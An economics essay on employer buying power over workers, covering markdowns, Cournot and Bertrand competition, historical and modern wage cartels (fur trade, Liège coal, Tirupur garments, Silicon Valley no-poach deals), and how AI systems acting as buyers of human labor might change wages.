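American employers' power seems to have changed over time in ways that the number of local employers does not explain. Yeh and colleagues found that the overall markdown in manufacturing fell from the late 1970s to the early 2000s and then rose sharply. In a question-and-answer piece about the study, *Monopsony in the U.S. labor market*, they plot the markdown against the local concentration of employment, and the two do not move together. *Labor Market Power* (Berger, Herkenhoff and Mongey, 2022) starts from concentration and finds a trend more favorable to workers. Local markets became less concentrated,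 which in its model added 4 percentage points to labor's share of income between 1977 and 2013. The paper still estimates that employers' power leaves output about 21% below its efficient level.

Fukui and colleagues explain how markdowns could rise even as local competition increases. They study how easily an employer can replace a worker, while most of the theory is about how easily a worker can replace an employer. In their model, output depends on both the worker's know-how and the firm's technology, and the firm can make know-how matter less by standardizing more of the tasks.

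If *z* is the quality of the technology, *ω* the worker's know-how and *s* the share of tasks the firm has standardized, the output of a job is

*z*<sup>*s*</sup> × *ω*<sup>1 − *s*</sup>

If one applicant has four times the know-how of another, the better one produces four times as much when no tasks are standardized, twice as much when half are, and only 15% more when nine-tenths are. At that point the employer has little reason to pay extra for the better applicant or to worry about losing either of them, because the job keeps its value while vacant and almost anyone can fill it.

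Standardization differs from automation because the firm still needs a person for every task. Fukui and colleagues quote an account of warehouses where training time fell from two or three weeks to two or three days after workers began following spoken instructions from a device. But standardization also makes jobs easier to find. In the model, this offsets the loss if all firms are alike, and labor's share of total income falls only when better firms standardize more. The model can account for several patterns in low-wage services, including strong productivity growth with weak wage growth, but so could other explanations. It covers standardized work in general and does not measure AI's effect on wages.

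In October 2026, Philip Lane, the chief economist of the European Central Bank, said in Dublin that AI's potential to replace some workers could weaken their bargaining power, slow wage growth and reduce labor's share of income. According to WinFuture's *EZB-Chefökonom* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report, Lane also said that AI had not yet changed labor market trends. Euro area inflation was about twice the bank's 2% target, but low hiring made it harder for workers to demand raises. WinFuture's headline, that AI weakens workers and lets salaries stagnate, overstates Lane's quoted remarks.

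The mechanism Lane describes requires only that the employer could plausibly turn to AI if negotiations failed, even if AI never replaces anyone. That possibility improves the employer's outside option. Fukui and colleagues cite a model by Leduc and Liu in which the threat of automation weakens workers' bargaining power during booms, when they could otherwise push for more.

Evidence from the United States seems to point the other way. The Taiwanese news report *美勞動市場「買方壟斷」鬆動 勞工議價能力顯著提升* (方, 2026) cites an estimate by Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, that the average markdown was about 30% from 2016 to 2022 and has since fallen by about 10 percentage points. By this estimate, workers now keep nearly 80 cents of each extra dollar they generate, up from 70. Revelio attributes the fall to the high rate of quitting after the pandemic and to strong wage growth among low-paid workers. Markdowns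 fell more in occupations more exposed to AI, which Revelio takes as an early hint that AI may strengthen those workers' position.

That hint is weak because a markdown can shrink either when pay rises or when the work loses value. If an hour of work is worth $50 and earns $35, the markdown is 30%. If AI then reduces the value of that hour to $43.75 while the wage stays at $35, the markdown drops to 20% but the worker gains nothing. Wages are slow to fall, so this is a real possibility in the occupations where AI does more of the work. Telling the two apart would require knowing how pay and productivity each changed in those jobs.

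Revelio's figures also don't fit easily with data on labor's share of income. If workers' pay rose from 70 to 80 cents per dollar of value and nothing else changed, their share of income would increase by about a seventh. Yet in *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline*, Garga and Olivei (2026) find that labor's share has fallen across many industries since the pandemic. They see some role for technology and only limited evidence of a separate increase in firms' market power, though they leave open that technology itself may have increased that power.

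The two findings can both be true, because labor's share also falls when machines take over more of production or when firms raise their prices relative to their costs. But those changes would have had to be large and fast to lower labor's share despite the improvement Revelio reports. It seems more likely that the markdown fell by less than 10 points, or that some of its fall reflects work losing value.

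In Revelio's comparison of occupations, engineers have a markdown of only about 17%, against 46% for advertising, marketing and sales managers, and people with standardized, portable skills generally do well. This is compatible with the findings of Fukui and colleagues, because a standardized skill is different from a standardized job. An engineer's training is useful to many employers and takes years to acquire, so the engineer can leave easily and is hard to replace. A warehouse worker who follows instructions from a headset can also leave easily, but the employer can train a replacement within a week.

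The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* blames slow wage growth on deliberate policy choices that strengthened employers, and says technology had little to do with it. Revelio's data give this some support, since markdowns are about 3 points lower for each additional 10 percentage points of union coverage. This is a correlation, though, and unions may be more common in jobs where workers were already in a stronger position. Still, if replaceability lowers pay by weakening workers' bargaining position, institutions that strengthen that position should help even when technology caused the weakness.

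### What would change if the buyer were an AI system?

Nearly all these estimates come from employers that had rivals, so they probably understate the power of a united AI buyer, which would lose no workers to competitors. As an invented example, suppose an η of 2 consists of 1.7 from workers who would go to rivals and 0.3 from people who would stop working. For the united buyer, η would start at 0.3, and if it stayed there the rule would give a markdown of 77%. η would probably rise as pay approached what people could get by not working, but the markdown would clearly still be larger than if the buyer had rivals.

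The low elasticity on Mechanical Turk may apply best to AI buyers, because much of what AI agents now buy from people is short tasks posted by strangers. Mechanical Turk workers have no commute or colleagues to tie them to one buyer, yet their acceptance of tasks barely responded to pay. Many of the tasks AI agents buy are also standardized in the sense Fukui and colleagues describe. On RentAHuman, where workers far outnumber jobs, a buyer who needs someone to hold a sign has little reason to care which worker does it.

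If hiring costs are a main source of employers' power, however, as Bloesch and colleagues argue, then an AI buyer that can find, vet and instruct thousands of people at almost no cost would have less of this power than a human employer. It would also spend less of the markdown on hiring, so more of any markdown that remained would be profit.

Concerns about fairness limit how far employers underpay workers, but it is unclear whether they would still do so if AI systems were the buyers. Part of the limit comes from workers, who may put in less effort for a buyer they think is cheating them and could do the same when the buyer is an AI system. The rest comes from managers who have to face their staff or who dislike paying badly. An AI buyer would hold back for that reason only if its training had given it a similar reluctance.

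The markdown would also be a poor measure of how well off people were. If competition from AI reduced the value of someone's work to $12 an hour, they would earn only $12 an hour even with no markdown.

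## How much does another buyer raise the price?

Suppose a second employer moves to the town where a lone employer paid $30 an hour for work worth $50. In theory, the wage rises to $36.67 if the employers compete by choosing how many people to hire, and to $50 if they compete by outbidding each other.

### Competing on numbers or on pay

The lower figure comes from a model by the nineteenth-century French mathematician Augustin Cournot. Each employer decides how many people to hire, taking the other's hiring as given, and the wage settles at the level that attracts the total number of workers they want.

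Suppose the two employers start with 100 workers each at $30. If one of them hires another person, everyone's wage rises by 10 cents, but the rival pays half of those raises. The new worker therefore adds about $40 to the employer's wage bill, rather than the $50 it would add if one employer had all 200 workers, and is worth hiring. Both employers keep hiring until each has about 133 workers, when one more would cost $36.67 in wages plus about $13.33 in raises, or $50 in total.

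With *n* identical employers, the wage is 10 + 40 × *n* / (*n* + 1).

| Employers | Wage | Workers hired | Workers' gain per hour | Employers' combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30.00 | 200 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| 2 | $36.67 | 267 | $3,556 | $3,556 |
| 4 | $42.00 | 320 | $5,120 | $2,560 |
| 9 | $46.00 | 360 | $6,480 | $1,440 |

The second employer adds $6.67 to the wage, while the tenth would add only 36 cents.

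Real employers differ in size. In Cournot's model, the gap between a worker's value and the wage, as a share of the wage, equals the employer's share of the market's workers divided by the elasticity of labor supply to the whole market. *Monopsony Power in the Labor Market* (Azar and Marinescu, 2024) shows that the average gap then depends on the sum of the squared market shares. Antitrust officials call this sum the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) and usually put it on a scale up to 10,000. Two equal employers give 5,000 and four give 2,500. One employer with 80% of the workers and four with 5% each give 6,500, so workers there would probably do worse than with two equal employers, even though five are hiring. Counting AI buyers could likewise overstate competition if one of them did most of the buying.

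The $50 answer comes from Joseph Bertrand, another French mathematician, who criticized Cournot's model in 1883. If both employers pay $30, either one can offer $30.01, hire everyone and nearly double its profit. The other then has to offer more, and the bidding stops only at $50, the same wage workers would get if a hundred employers were competing for them.

But this result holds only if each employer has room for everyone. If each has only 100 places, a wage of $30, the same as with one employer, fills all 200. Neither gains by offering more, because it has no room for more workers. If the employers first choose how many places to build and then bid for workers, the standard result is Cournot's $36.67.

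The rival must also value the work about as highly as the first employer does. If an hour of work is worth only $35 to the rival, it stops bidding at $35, and the first employer doesn't have to pay more than that. If an hour is worth only $20 to the rival, the first employer keeps paying $30, as it would without a rival. A second AI buyer with little use for human labor would likewise raise pay little or not at all.

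Differences between jobs also weaken competition, because a slightly higher wage no longer attracts every worker. Berger, Herkenhoff and Mongey's model combines these differences with Cournot competition. Even a tiny employer has some power over wages because people prefer particular jobs. An employer with a large share of the market has more, because many of its workers could leave only by changing their line of work, moving away or giving up work. As an invented example, suppose η, the supply elasticity facing the buyer, is 10 for a tiny employer and 0.5 for one that is the entire market. Work worth $50 then pays about $17 with one employer, $24 with two equal employers, $32 with four and $39 with ten. As more equal employers enter, pay rises toward $45.45 but never exceeds it.

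Azar and Marinescu note that economists generally consider simple Bertrand competition unrealistic for labor. It seems unrealistic even for short online tasks such as holding a sign, which are much the same job whoever pays for them. Mechanical Turk has many buyers, but acceptance there barely responds to pay, so a slightly better offer does not attract every worker, as it would under Bertrand competition. Cournot's model probably fits better where the number of jobs depends on what the buyer has already built, as with maintenance work at a data center.

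### When hospitals merge

Wages tend to be lower where there are fewer employers, but that alone is weak evidence that having fewer employers lowers wages. A rural county with few employers may have low wages partly because living there is cheap. Wages can also rise as a market becomes more concentrated, if its largest firm has grown by becoming more productive.

Mergers are a better test because they remove an employer on a known date. In *Employer Consolidation and Wages*, Prager and Schmitt (2021) compared wage growth in American labor markets with and without hospital mergers. They divided 84 mergers into four groups by how much they raised concentration, and found an effect only in the group with the largest increases. *Competitive labor markets boost wage growth*, the researchers' summary in Microeconomic Insights, reports that over the following four years, wages in those markets were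 6.8% lower for nursing and pharmacy workers than they would otherwise have been, and 4.0% lower for skilled staff outside health care professions. There was no detectable change for cafeteria workers and others whose skills are useful in many industries.

These very large mergers raised the index by an average of 2,764 points, counting only hospitals, which is more than a merger between two of three equal hospitals would. In the town, going from three employers to two cuts the wage by about 8%, from $40 to $36.67. That is close to the estimate for nursing and pharmacy workers, but the match may be a coincidence because the town's supply line is invented.

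Wage growth did not slow when the merging hospitals were in different labor markets, which left workers with as many local employers as before. This suggests that the slowdown elsewhere came from buyer power, not from new managers cutting pay for other reasons. The effect also appeared weaker where unions were strong.

The results do not fully fit Cournot's model, in which wages fall because employers hire fewer people. Prager and Schmitt found no drop in employment, though their estimates were noisy. Bargaining is a simpler explanation. After a merger, a nurse who is refused a raise has one fewer hospital to move to. Hospitals that did not merge, which made up 70% of those in the affected markets, can then offer smaller raises too.

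### Rival empires and the price of beaver

The North American fur trade is an older case, in which rival powers bought from people who belonged to neither. European hatters wanted beaver fur for felt, and Indigenous hunters exchanged pelts for guns, kettles, cloth and tobacco. The Hudson's Bay Company, chartered in England in 1670, mostly waited for sellers at its coastal posts, while French traders went inland to meet them.

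The economic historians Carlos and Lewis used the Hudson's Bay Company's accounts to build an index of the prices it paid for furs. At the company's Fort Albany post, the index stayed near 70 from 1713 to 1731, then jumped to 81 in 1732, when the French trader la Vérendrye entered the region. At its York Factory post, the index settled at about 70 in 1724 and jumped in 1738, the year la Vérendrye opened a post nearby. Prices kept rising at both posts.

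Fur prices in Europe were rising too, and Carlos and Lewis credit both this rise and French competition. The timing suggests that competition mattered a great deal. A pelt that had sold for about 5 shillings in London in the 1710s sold for more than 8 in 1728, yet sellers at Fort Albany saw little of the increase until the French arrived. The two posts supplied the same London market but raised their prices six years apart, each when a French trader appeared. Carlos and Lewis (1993) found in *Indians, the Beaver, and the Bay* that prices were steadier at Churchill, a third post, where the company faced no French competition.

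The sellers played the two sides against each other, brought in more furs and spent more of their earnings on luxuries. Some contemporaries claimed that higher prices made Indigenous hunters work less, but the trading records suggest they worked more.

Hunters killed beaver faster than the animals could reproduce. No one counted the population at the time, but simulations by Carlos and Lewis suggest that after the 1730s it fell to about half the level that would have supported the largest sustainable harvest. York Factory took in an average of 34,300 beaver pelts a year from 1740 to 1743 and only 15,500 a year in the 1760s. The stock around Churchill also declined, but Carlos and Lewis found no overharvesting there.

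Hunters could have avoided this outcome by limiting their catch, even at higher prices, but no hunter could be sure that a beaver left alive would still be there next year. Custom let outsiders hunt on another group's territory for food, which protected people from starvation but weakened the incentive to conserve. A bidding war can leave sellers poorer in the long run if they share a resource and nobody controls how much of it they sell.

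After Britain took over New France in 1763, Montreal merchants formed the North West Company, which became the Hudson's Bay Company's main rival. Their competition raised fur prices and made trade goods cheaper, but it also brought violence and more alcohol, according to *Fur Trade Rivalries (1795-1821)*. Both companies were close to ruin by the late 1810s, and they merged in 1821. Carlos and Hoffman (1986) found in *The North American Fur Trade* that the merger achieved the highest joint profit, but that the long bargaining beforehand had depleted the animals and so wasted much of the potential gain.

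The merged company closed redundant posts, and sellers across most of its territory had no other buyer. It kept fur prices low and paid in credit that sellers could spend only at its own posts, according to eCampusOntario's textbook chapter *Economics of Fur Trade*. It began paying cash only in the late nineteenth century, when the railroad brought rival traders closer. The evidence on prices after 1821 is less precise than the index for the previous century. The same chapter also argues that the monopoly was probably better for Indigenous people overall, because the company discouraged alcohol and paid attention to conservation.

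Competition survived near the border with the United States. Around Rainy Lake, west of Lake Superior, the Hudson's Bay Company first offered Indigenous traders such good terms that they stopped dealing with a small rival, then bought up the local wild rice to starve the rival's men out. The American Fur Company was harder to dislodge. In 1833 the Hudson's Bay Company agreed to pay it £300 a year to abandon its posts along that part of the border, according to the National Park Service's *The Environment and the Fur Trade Experience in Voyageurs National Park, 1730-1870*. William Aitken, the American trader who made the deal, wrote the next year that goods now cost more and that the free ammunition and tobacco given for the past 15 years had stopped. The timing suggests that the agreement raised prices, though Aitken may have had other reasons to raise them.

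In the Snake River country farther west, the company tried to trap out the beaver so that American competitors would have no reason to come. *Clearing the Country* (Ott, 1997) traces this policy through nine expeditions between 1824 and 1831. Anyone who hoped to sell beaver from that region later would have lost both the animals and the chance of a second buyer.

Sellers could also recruit buyers. According to Hall's *Before the Medicine Line* (2017), Blackfoot traders on the northwest plains had opposed American expansion, but after the merger they encouraged American companies to come to the upper Missouri River, which forced the buyers to compete again. At Red River, in what is now Manitoba, Métis traders sold furs to Americans despite the monopoly. In 1849 a jury convicted one of them, Guillaume Sayer, but an armed crowd was outside the courthouse and the judge imposed no sentence. OpenTextBC's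 *The New HBC and the New Nation to 1860* treats the trial as the end of the monopoly in practice.

### The bidding for AI researchers

AI companies have recently shown how much rival buyers can raise the price of labor. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), citing *Wired*, reports that in the summer of 2025 Meta tried to hire leading researchers from its competitors with packages of up to $300 million over four years. A Meta spokesperson called such statements false, but *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that OpenAI raised its pay after losing people to Meta.

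The largest reported offer was Meta's to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. Tulloch turned down as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years, according to Axios' *Wizards, not workers, win AI's talent lottery* (2025). That figure assumed the highest bonuses and a strong share price. He joined Meta a few months later for undisclosed pay and by September 2026 was leaving again, according to 金融界's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026). The offer therefore shows only what Meta was prepared to bid.

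Very few people could attract such bids. Perhaps only a few hundred can build the most advanced AI systems at scale (Mealha, 2026, *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes*). In China, a headhunter quoted in 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* thinks about 200 people could lead the training of a large model. One complete training experiment can cost tens of millions of yuan, so someone who already knows which approaches fail can save a company far more than their salary.

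In China, ByteDance used to be the most generous employer of AI researchers, and in the past year Tencent began to compete hard for the same people. The pay an ordinary researcher would accept rose from just over 1 million yuan a year to more than 2 million (nearly $300,000). Doctoral interns at the largest companies can now earn in two days what they averaged in a month two years ago. It is unclear how much of this increase Tencent caused, because several start-ups raised large sums around the same time and the work may have become more valuable.

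Even in China these gains went to people with AI research skills, and on RentAHuman the median offer was $25. Rival buyers raise a price only when together they want to buy more than sellers will supply at the lower price. If 10,000 people in the town would each work for $10 and all the employers together needed only 400, the wage would stay close to $10 no matter how many employers there were.

### Grain traders in Kenya and coffee mills in Rwanda

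Adding traders to a market does not always increase competition, because newcomers may go along with the existing traders' prices instead of undercutting them. In *Competition and Entry in Agricultural Markets*, Bergquist and Dinerstein (2020) paid grain traders in Kenya to enter markets where they had not worked before, and prices barely changed. In a separate experiment that reduced traders' costs, the traders passed on only about a fifth of the saving to customers. They behaved much as if they were maximizing their joint profit. However, the experiments measured what customers paid for maize, not what farmers received, so they are only indirect evidence about buyer power.

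In Rwanda, an additional buyer made coffee farmers worse off. Some coffee mills there also lend farmers money or supplies before the harvest, and some make a second payment after the season ends. Courts can do little if either side breaks its promise, so the arrangement depends on both sides wanting to deal with each other again.

A competing mill makes a farmer's promise to repay a loan harder to keep. Suppose a mill lends a farmer $30 in the spring and plans to deduct the loan from the $100 it will pay for the crop. At harvest time, a rival that lent nothing can offer $90. The farmer is $20 better off selling to the rival and not repaying the loan. A mill that expects this will not lend, and the farmer has to get through the months before the harvest without the money.

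Macchiavello and Morjaria (2021), in *Competition and Relational Contracts in the Rwanda Coffee Chain*, found that where competition between mills was stronger, mills and farmers used fewer long-term arrangements and mills performed worse. An additional mill reduced the total amount of coffee that farmers sold to mills and left farmers worse off. Comparing mills that have many competitors with mills that have few could mislead, since new mills may choose the best coffee areas. The researchers therefore used an engineering model of where mills could best operate to isolate differences in competition that came from geography.

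The same problem could arise wherever a buyer spends money on a seller before getting anything back, for example by training a worker. In the United Arab Emirates, employers recruited fewer new migrants once workers could leave after one contract. The problem matters much less for an AI buyer that pays for each task on completion, and enforceable loans would remove most of it. If a farmer had to repay the $30 whoever bought the crop, he would keep only $60 of the rival's $90 offer, compared with $70 from the mill that made the loan. The rival would have to bid more than $100 to win the sale.

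## When can buyers keep a cartel together?

When the two employers in the town compete over how many people to hire, they pay $36.67 an hour. If they agree to hire only 100 people each, the wage drops to $30 and they share the $4,000 an hour that a lone employer would earn. But either could earn more, at least for a while, by breaking the agreement.

### The temptation to cheat

Suppose both employers decide how many people to hire at the start of each round, which might be a week or a year. As long as they keep the agreement, each earns $2,000 an hour. If one of them hires 150 people instead of 100, the wage rises to $35 for everyone. The cheater earns $15 on each of its 150 workers, or $2,250 an hour, while the other employer earns $1,500. From the next round on, neither trusts the other, and each earns $1,778 an hour, as if they had never agreed.

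Cheating therefore brings in an extra $250 once and costs $222 in every later round. Let δ be what a dollar of next round's profit is worth to the employer now. Keeping the agreement pays if

2,000 / (1 − δ) ≥ 2,250 + 1,778 × δ / (1 − δ)

which is true when δ is at least 0.53. The cartel holds if both employers value next round's profit at 53% or more of this round's.

If the employers compete by outbidding each other, a cheater gains more but also loses more afterwards. By offering $30.01 it can hire all 200 workers and earn nearly $4,000, but the bidding war that follows wipes out all profit. The threshold is then 50%. With ten equal members it is 90%, because each earns only a tenth of the profit by being loyal and could take all of it, once, by cheating. (Ten employers that compete on numbers need about 75%.)

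In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) worked out how such thresholds depend on the market. They wrote about sellers, but their formulas also apply to buyers that compete on pay.

| Cartel | Lowest δ that holds it together |
|---|---|
| Two equal buyers | 50% |
| Ten equal buyers | 90% |
| Two buyers, but cheating goes unnoticed for six rounds | 89% |
| Two buyers, one with only a fifth of the workers | 80% |
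| Two buyers, with an even chance each round that a newcomer bids profits away | 67% |
| Two buyers, in a market that shrinks by 20% each round | 63% |
| Two buyers, in a boom that raises profits 50% above average | 60% |

Shorter rounds help a cartel because the other members can retaliate before a cheater has gained much. An employer that can borrow at 12% a year values next year's dollar at about 89 cents, so ten such employers that set pay once a year would just miss their 90% threshold. If they could change pay every month, they would meet it easily, because next month's dollar is worth about 99 cents. Software that revises its offers within seconds would shorten the round further.

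With these numbers, almost any small group of buyers could collude. Ivaldi and colleagues caution that the theory identifies which agreements could last but is little help in predicting whether firms will reach one.

### Detection, punishment and side payments

Cartel members have to notice cheating before they can punish it. An employer that suddenly can't find staff may have a rival that is secretly paying more, or workers may have moved away. If the employer ignores every shortage, its rival can cheat freely, but if it responds with a permanent bidding war, the first shortage caused by bad luck ends the cartel. In the model, the best response is a bidding war that lasts just long enough to make cheating unprofitable, followed by a return to the low wage. A few months of higher wages could therefore be part of how a cartel works.

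A cartel can also remove the opportunity to cheat, as South Africa's gold mines did by recruiting migrants through a joint organization.

Masur and Posner (2023), in *Horizontal Collusion and Parallel Wage Setting in Labor Markets*, argue that wage cartels probably last longer than price cartels because cheating costs an employer more. Like a monopsonist, a firm that raises its offer to attract new people usually has to raise its existing staff's pay too. In Masur and Posner's example, these raises bring the cost of each recruit hired at $110,000 to $160,000. The firm also can't easily cut pay again if a competitor matches the raise, whereas a shop can end a secret discount the following week. They reach this conclusion even though wage cartels should be hard to police, since workers usually know less about other employers' pay than shoppers know about prices, and the same may be true of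 rival employers.

Some of these obstacles also work against the cartel. When workers rarely change jobs, the other members can't easily punish a cheater by hiring away its staff. Employers in such a market already compete weakly, so they have less to gain from an agreement. Masur and Posner acknowledge this and call their conclusion tentative. Their argument depends on a lasting workforce. A buyer of one-off tasks could raise its offer one day and lower it the next, so cheating would cost it much less.

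Side payments can hold together a cartel whose members differ in size. Suppose one of the town's two employers has only a fifth of the workers. It earns $800 an hour from the cartel but could earn nearly $4,000 once by outbidding its partner. If both employers have a δ of 60%, the small one will cheat. The large employer can prevent this by paying it $800 for every round in which it doesn't outbid. That is just enough to keep the small employer in the cartel, and the large employer's remaining $2,400 is enough to keep it in too. The Hudson's Bay Company's £300 a year to the American Fur Company was a similar payment, although it removed a competitor from the area instead of keeping one in a cartel.

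### Buyers outside the cartel

Now suppose the town has three employers and only two of them collude. When all three decide independently how many people to hire, the wage is $40 and each employer earns $1,000 an hour. The two colluders hire fewer people to push the wage down, but the outsider hires more because labor is cheaper. The wage settles at $36.67. The outsider then earns $1,778 an hour and the colluders earn $889 each, less than before they colluded.

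If the outsider instead had only 100 places and couldn't expand, the colluders would cut their combined hiring from 200 to 150, the wage would fall to $35, and each colluder would earn $1,125. The outsider would earn $1,500 without cutting its own hiring, so it would have no reason to report the cartel. Each colluder would also notice that being an outsider pays better.

*Wage Fixing* (Gottfries and Jarosch, 2025) studies the same problem in a more realistic model. Employers announce wages, workers take time to find better jobs, and some employers agree not to pay above a ceiling. When the cartel lowers pay across the market, employers outside it expand and draw away its workers. Replacing those workers is expensive, which limits how far the cartel can push wages down.

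An employer cartel does the most harm when few firms remain outside it, or when those outside can't make much use of extra workers. For example, an outsider may need expensive machines for every new worker, or may produce little more with extra staff. High unemployment also helps the cartel, because outsiders can hire unemployed people instead of the cartel's workers. If AI put many people out of work, the same reasoning suggests that a cartel of AI buyers would be easier to keep together and would do more damage.

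In a market with a few large employers, a cartel member knows that leaving would restart competition for everyone, including itself. But a small member of a large cartel can hope that the others will keep colluding without it.

Gottfries and Jarosch applied the model to American poultry processing. The Justice Department alleged that processors with more than 90% of the relevant labor market had shared pay data and coordinated pay for two decades, and several settled for millions of dollars. In a similar market, the model gives wage losses of only 2–3%, but the loss rises from just over 2% to about 6% if unemployment is 10% instead of 6%. These losses are in addition to whatever workers already lose to employers' individual market power. The figures are model estimates, and nobody has measured what poultry workers would have earned without the alleged conspiracy.

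### Coal mines around Liège

Most cartels are secret, which makes them hard to study. In nineteenth-century Belgium, cartels that restricted sales were legal. Agreements among employers to hold down wages were illegal only if a court found them "unjust" and "abusive", and the law punished workers much more harshly than employers for banding together.

*Colluding Against Workers* (Delabastita and Rubens, 2024) uses these conditions to study 227 Belgian coal firms between 1845 and 1913. Government engineers inspected every mine each year and recorded its output, workforce and spending.

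At first the larger mines coordinated wages through an employers' association, which set no quotas and did not punish members who departed from the agreed wages. Then, on July 1, 1897, 27 Liège firms formed a cartel that much better fits the theory of what makes collusion last. The members gave the cartel control over their sales and voted on how much coal to sell. A firm that exceeded its quota paid 50 francs for each extra ton, about five times its selling price. The directors met at least 12 times a year, and each agreement bound the members for five years. The cartel controlled 75–80% of coal sales in the Liège basin.

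Delabastita and Rubens tested whether the mines colluded against workers by comparing the actual gap between workers' pay and their value with two benchmarks. They measured the gap from production data, much as Yeh and colleagues did for American factories, without assuming anything about collusion. They based the benchmarks on how workers responded to wages. Within a municipality, mines had to pay about 1% more to attract 1% more workers. A mine with a tenth of the local jobs would then pay workers about 91% of their value if it acted alone, while mines that colluded perfectly would pay 50%. The closer actual pay was to 50% of workers' value, the stronger the evidence of collusion.

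Until the 1870s, workers at the median mine received about two-thirds of what an extra worker added. By the 1880s and 1890s they received around 60%. The average across mines, weighted by employment, fell from about 57% to 45% and was below half after 1900.

The decline before 1900 seems to have had causes other than collusion. After 1900, the gap jumped to the level expected under perfect collusion. It also widened at mines that had not joined the cartel. Delabastita and Rubens estimate that the cartel cut both wages and employment by 6–17% compared with the looser coordination before it, and by 10–25% compared with no collusion at all. They think the smaller figures are more accurate, because these mines sold into an international market and had little control over the price of coal.

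The study is more convincing about the direction of the effect than about its size. In the main version of the analysis, the data rule out independent behavior in every year from 1901 except 1903, but only at a lenient statistical standard. A more restrictive version does so only from 1908. The estimate of how workers responded to pay relies on the coal boom of 1871–75 and on the cartel itself, and a standard test suggests that these two sources conflict.

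The cartel limited coal output, which reduced the need for miners even though the cartel had no rule about wages or jobs. If AI companies agreed to limit how much they build, they could lower what they pay for human labor in the same way, even if nobody mentioned pay.

The mines outside the cartel did not break it, perhaps partly because they could not expand quickly. Mining required a concession from the state, and the narrow coal seams made cutting machines nearly useless. Workers could do little either, because strikes remained illegal until 1921. The members kept renewing the agreement until a national cartel replaced it in 1935.

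### Garment makers in Tirupur

Colluding employers have to agree on a wage before they can enforce it, and discussing wages may be risky. Agreeing is easier if they already have the same number in mind, which economists call a focal point. Sharma (2024), in *Collusion Among Employers in India*, argues that large garment makers use the legal minimum wage as their focal point, turning it into a maximum.

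Garment makers in the industry's local associations pay 43% of their workers almost exactly the minimum wage. Other garment makers pay only 15% of their workers that amount and illegally pay most of the rest less. Foreign clothing brands check that their suppliers pay at least the minimum, but these checks can't explain why association members so rarely pay more.

The main garment makers' association in Tirupur, a southern Indian city with nearly a third of the country's garment workers, seems to discourage members from paying above the minimum wage. New members serve two years on probation, and 75% of those that never paid above the minimum became permanent members, compared with 37% of those that did. When export prices rose modestly, garment makers outside the association increased both pay and employment by about 10%. Members changed neither, turning down business to keep wages where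 they were.

The agreement broke down when members had much more to gain from defecting. After labor audits uncovered serious violations at several large factories in Vietnam, 26 fashion brands temporarily moved production to India. The Tirupur exporters that already supplied those brands received prices about 25% higher. These exporters included 13% of the association's members, and those members raised pay by 9%, to well above the minimum, and employment by 8%. This fits the prediction that cartels are most fragile in a boom.

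The best evidence of a cartel comes from firms that received none of these orders. When an independent employer's neighbors start paying more, it has to raise its own pay and usually ends up with fewer workers. Garment makers outside the association followed this pattern, with pay up 5% and employment down 6%. But members without new orders raised pay by about 6% and employment by almost 9%, starting two months after the others. This makes sense if an agreement had been holding down both pay and employment and had just collapsed.

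The other members' extra output doesn't seem to have come mainly from orders passed on by the busy members. The other members sold most of it to their existing customers, at unchanged prices. Extra orders should also have raised their profits, but profits fell by about 5%, as we would expect if they had lost the benefit of a cartel.

Sharma infers that members punished cheating by competing for about six months. Without the collusion, average pay would be 9.6% higher and employment 17% higher, even if each firm still used its own buyer power. These estimates depend more on the model than the evidence of collusion does.

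Paying the minimum wage is legal, so antitrust law offers little help. A higher minimum might work better, because the firms would then coordinate on a higher wage. In the model, raising the minimum by half increases average pay by 32% and employment by 23%.

### No-poaching agreements in Silicon Valley

Employers can also hold down pay by promising not to recruit each other's staff, even if they don't agree on a wage. According to the Upjohn Institute's *Tech industry 'no-poach' agreements hurt worker pay and satisfaction*, eight large technology and entertainment firms secretly made such promises from at least 2005 through 2009. *The Silicon Valley No-Poach Conspiracy* (Posner and Zheng, 2025) describes a larger cartel of more than 40 firms, including Apple and Google, that lasted three decades.

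*Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley* (Gibson, 2024) compares salaries that employees reported to the website Glassdoor before and after a Justice Department investigation disrupted the agreements. The agreements had reduced salaries at the colluding firms by an average of 5.6%. After the firms abandoned them in 2009, salaries rose toward those at comparable firms that had not colluded, according to a summary by the research institute IZA.

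An agreement not to recruit each other's employees is easy to police, because a recruiter who breaks it has to contact someone at the other company. In emails quoted by Gibson, Steve Jobs, who ran Apple, complained to Google's Eric Schmidt that a Google recruiter had approached an Apple employee. Schmidt apologized and promised that the person responsible would "be terminated within the hour". Jobs replied with a smiley face. The punishment fell on an employee, and the companies enforced their agreement without a bidding war.

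The 5.6% figure may be too low. If companies outside the agreement could also keep their staff for less pay, a comparison with those companies would miss part of the damage. Gottfries and Jarosch (2026), in *No-Poach Agreements*, find a large effect of this kind in a model. When only two of ten employers in a local market agree not to poach, wages across the market fall by almost 5%, because people often get raises by moving to a better employer and the agreement blocks some of those moves. The model also implies that no-poaching agreements lower wages far more than wage fixing does.

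*How to Detect and Measure Labor Market Collusion?* examines collusion in Major League Baseball in 1986 and finds that players' losses varied widely with how easily they could change employers.

### What breaks a cartel?

Buyer cartels seem to last when a few members do most of the buying, outsiders can't expand, and everyone can check whether a simple rule is being followed. In Liège the rule was a number of tons, in Tirupur a published wage, and in Silicon Valley a ban on calling certain people. Such a rule is harder to write for jobs that differ in many ways. If members promised to pay "reasonable" wages, they would argue about whether a bonus or a shorter working day counted as cheating.

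Cartels that last are probably overrepresented among those economists study, because an agreement that collapses after a month leaves few records. The known cases may therefore make collusion look more stable than it usually is.

A cartel can fail when one member suddenly has much more to gain from hiring extra workers, as in Tirupur. New buyers can also end a cartel, as rival traders did in parts of the fur trade. A steady decline in demand should also weaken it, because members have less future profit to protect. If machines gradually replaced human workers, a cartel of AI buyers might break up for this reason, though human work would be worth less by then.

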